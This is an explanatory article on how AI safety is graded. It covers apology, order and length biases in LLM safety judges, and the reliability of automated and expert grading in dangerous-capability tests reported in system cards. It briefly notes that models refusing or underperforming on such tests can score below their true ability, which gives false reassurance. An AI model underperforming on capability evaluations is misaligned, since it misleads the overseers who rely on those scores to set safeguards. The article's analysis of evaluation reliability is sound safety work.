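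Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested pairwise safety grading with 11 judges from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. They paired each answer with a copy that differed only by an opening apology. The two were equally safe, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic copy as safer. Most other judges also preferred it, though Command R tended to choose the original, and Command R Plus almost always called a tie.

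Refusal-phrase matching makes a cruder version of this mistake by treating "I'm sorry" as evidence of a refusal. But near-identical pairs exaggerate the effect, because the apology is the only noticeable difference. In a more realistic test, the two answers came from different models, and the researchers added apologies to only one model's answers. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. That could still reverse a close comparison, especially as some models apologise more than others.

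In the realistic test, lengthening one model's answers by rewording them, without adding content, changed its win rate by less than 2.5 points. The order of the two answers mattered more, with a shift of 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. A developer can cancel the order bias by grading each pair in both orders, but there is no equally simple fix for the effect of apologies.

Judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily less sensitive to surface features such as apologies. If most of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree with people most of the time. Panels of judges were more robust than single judges, but surface features still affected them.

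### How developers grade dangerous capabilities

Developers also test whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. A high score on these tests can mean that the model needs stronger safeguards. The answers are often long plans that only specialists can assess. Developers publish some of the results in their system cards.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes both automated tests and expert review. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks with automated scoring, where a score above 0.80 counts as a notable capability. The biology and chemistry section doesn't report how closely the automated scores match experts' grades, so a reader can't tell whether 0.81 is meaningfully different from 0.79, which would fall below the threshold.

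Anthropic says the scoring in another automated test, which involves designing DNA, may reject some approaches that would work and accept some designs that wouldn't. The company plans to stop using the test. It had already dropped a different biology test from its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, partly over concerns about how that test's scorer worked.

Even multiple-choice scores can change when a developer updates a test. On the old version of a virology test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and all four scores are far above the expert average of 0.221. But a drop of 0.03 or 0.04 would put a model that scored 0.81 below a threshold of 0.80.

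For human review, experts work with the model on a scenario and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The September card plots each expert's rating separately, so readers can see the disagreement. Two chemists found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, while a third gave it a 0. If the two did give it a 3, the median is 3 and the mean is 2. With only three raters, one expert's experience with the model makes a large difference.

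In another exercise, five teams used AI to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Only two of the teams included plant disease specialists. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from those two teams, and Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That may be right, but the result would have been the same if the graders had missed important differences between the plans.

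Experts can also overrate a model outside their own field. Several who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most with subjects the user knew least about. One warned that this impression might arise partly because people have trouble recognising errors in unfamiliar subjects.

OpenAI avoids some of these problems by scoring answers against experimental results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis. The test has only 21 results. Another test measures how accurate a model's new computational methods are and grades their novelty separately, so a method can't earn accuracy points just for seeming original. For open-ended ideas about new threats, the company still relied on two leading experts, who concluded that the model showed weakness overall.

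### False alarms and false reassurance

An error near a threshold can lead to the wrong decision about safeguards. Suppose a model's score is the share of steps in a plan that a grader accepts as correct, and a score above 0.80 triggers stronger safeguards. If the grader accepts 95% of correct steps and 10% of incorrect ones, a model that gets 82% of steps right will score just under 0.80 and won't trigger the safeguards, though it should. If the grader instead accepts 30% of incorrect steps, a model that gets 78% right will score 0.81 and trigger them unnecessarily.

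Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.81 and 0.79 on the same virology task, on either side of Anthropic's threshold, so a small grading error could have moved either score across it. By contrast, grading errors probably didn't change the outcome of a trial in which biologists used Mythos Preview to write a laboratory protocol. The rubric listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure, and the threshold was an average of fewer than 1.8. The biologists' protocols averaged 4.3. For the true average to be below the threshold, the graders would have had to record more than two false failures per protocol on average.

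Refusals can also give false reassurance, because a model that declines to answer or leaves out details may score below its actual ability. Anthropic therefore ran several of the tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual training to refuse harmful requests. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed, though the company doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees, but objects that the decision relies heavily on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic reported no independent check of its evidence on these risks. If those experts shared a blind spot, more automated grading of the same plans might not reveal it.

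Anthropic applies safeguards before it is certain they are necessary, which reduces the harm a false reassurance could do. It treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, although it says it is hard to be fully confident of this. It also restricts access to some advanced biology capabilities, even though it judged the model below the higher threshold. Some of the burden falls on legitimate researchers, who may lose help with useful work.
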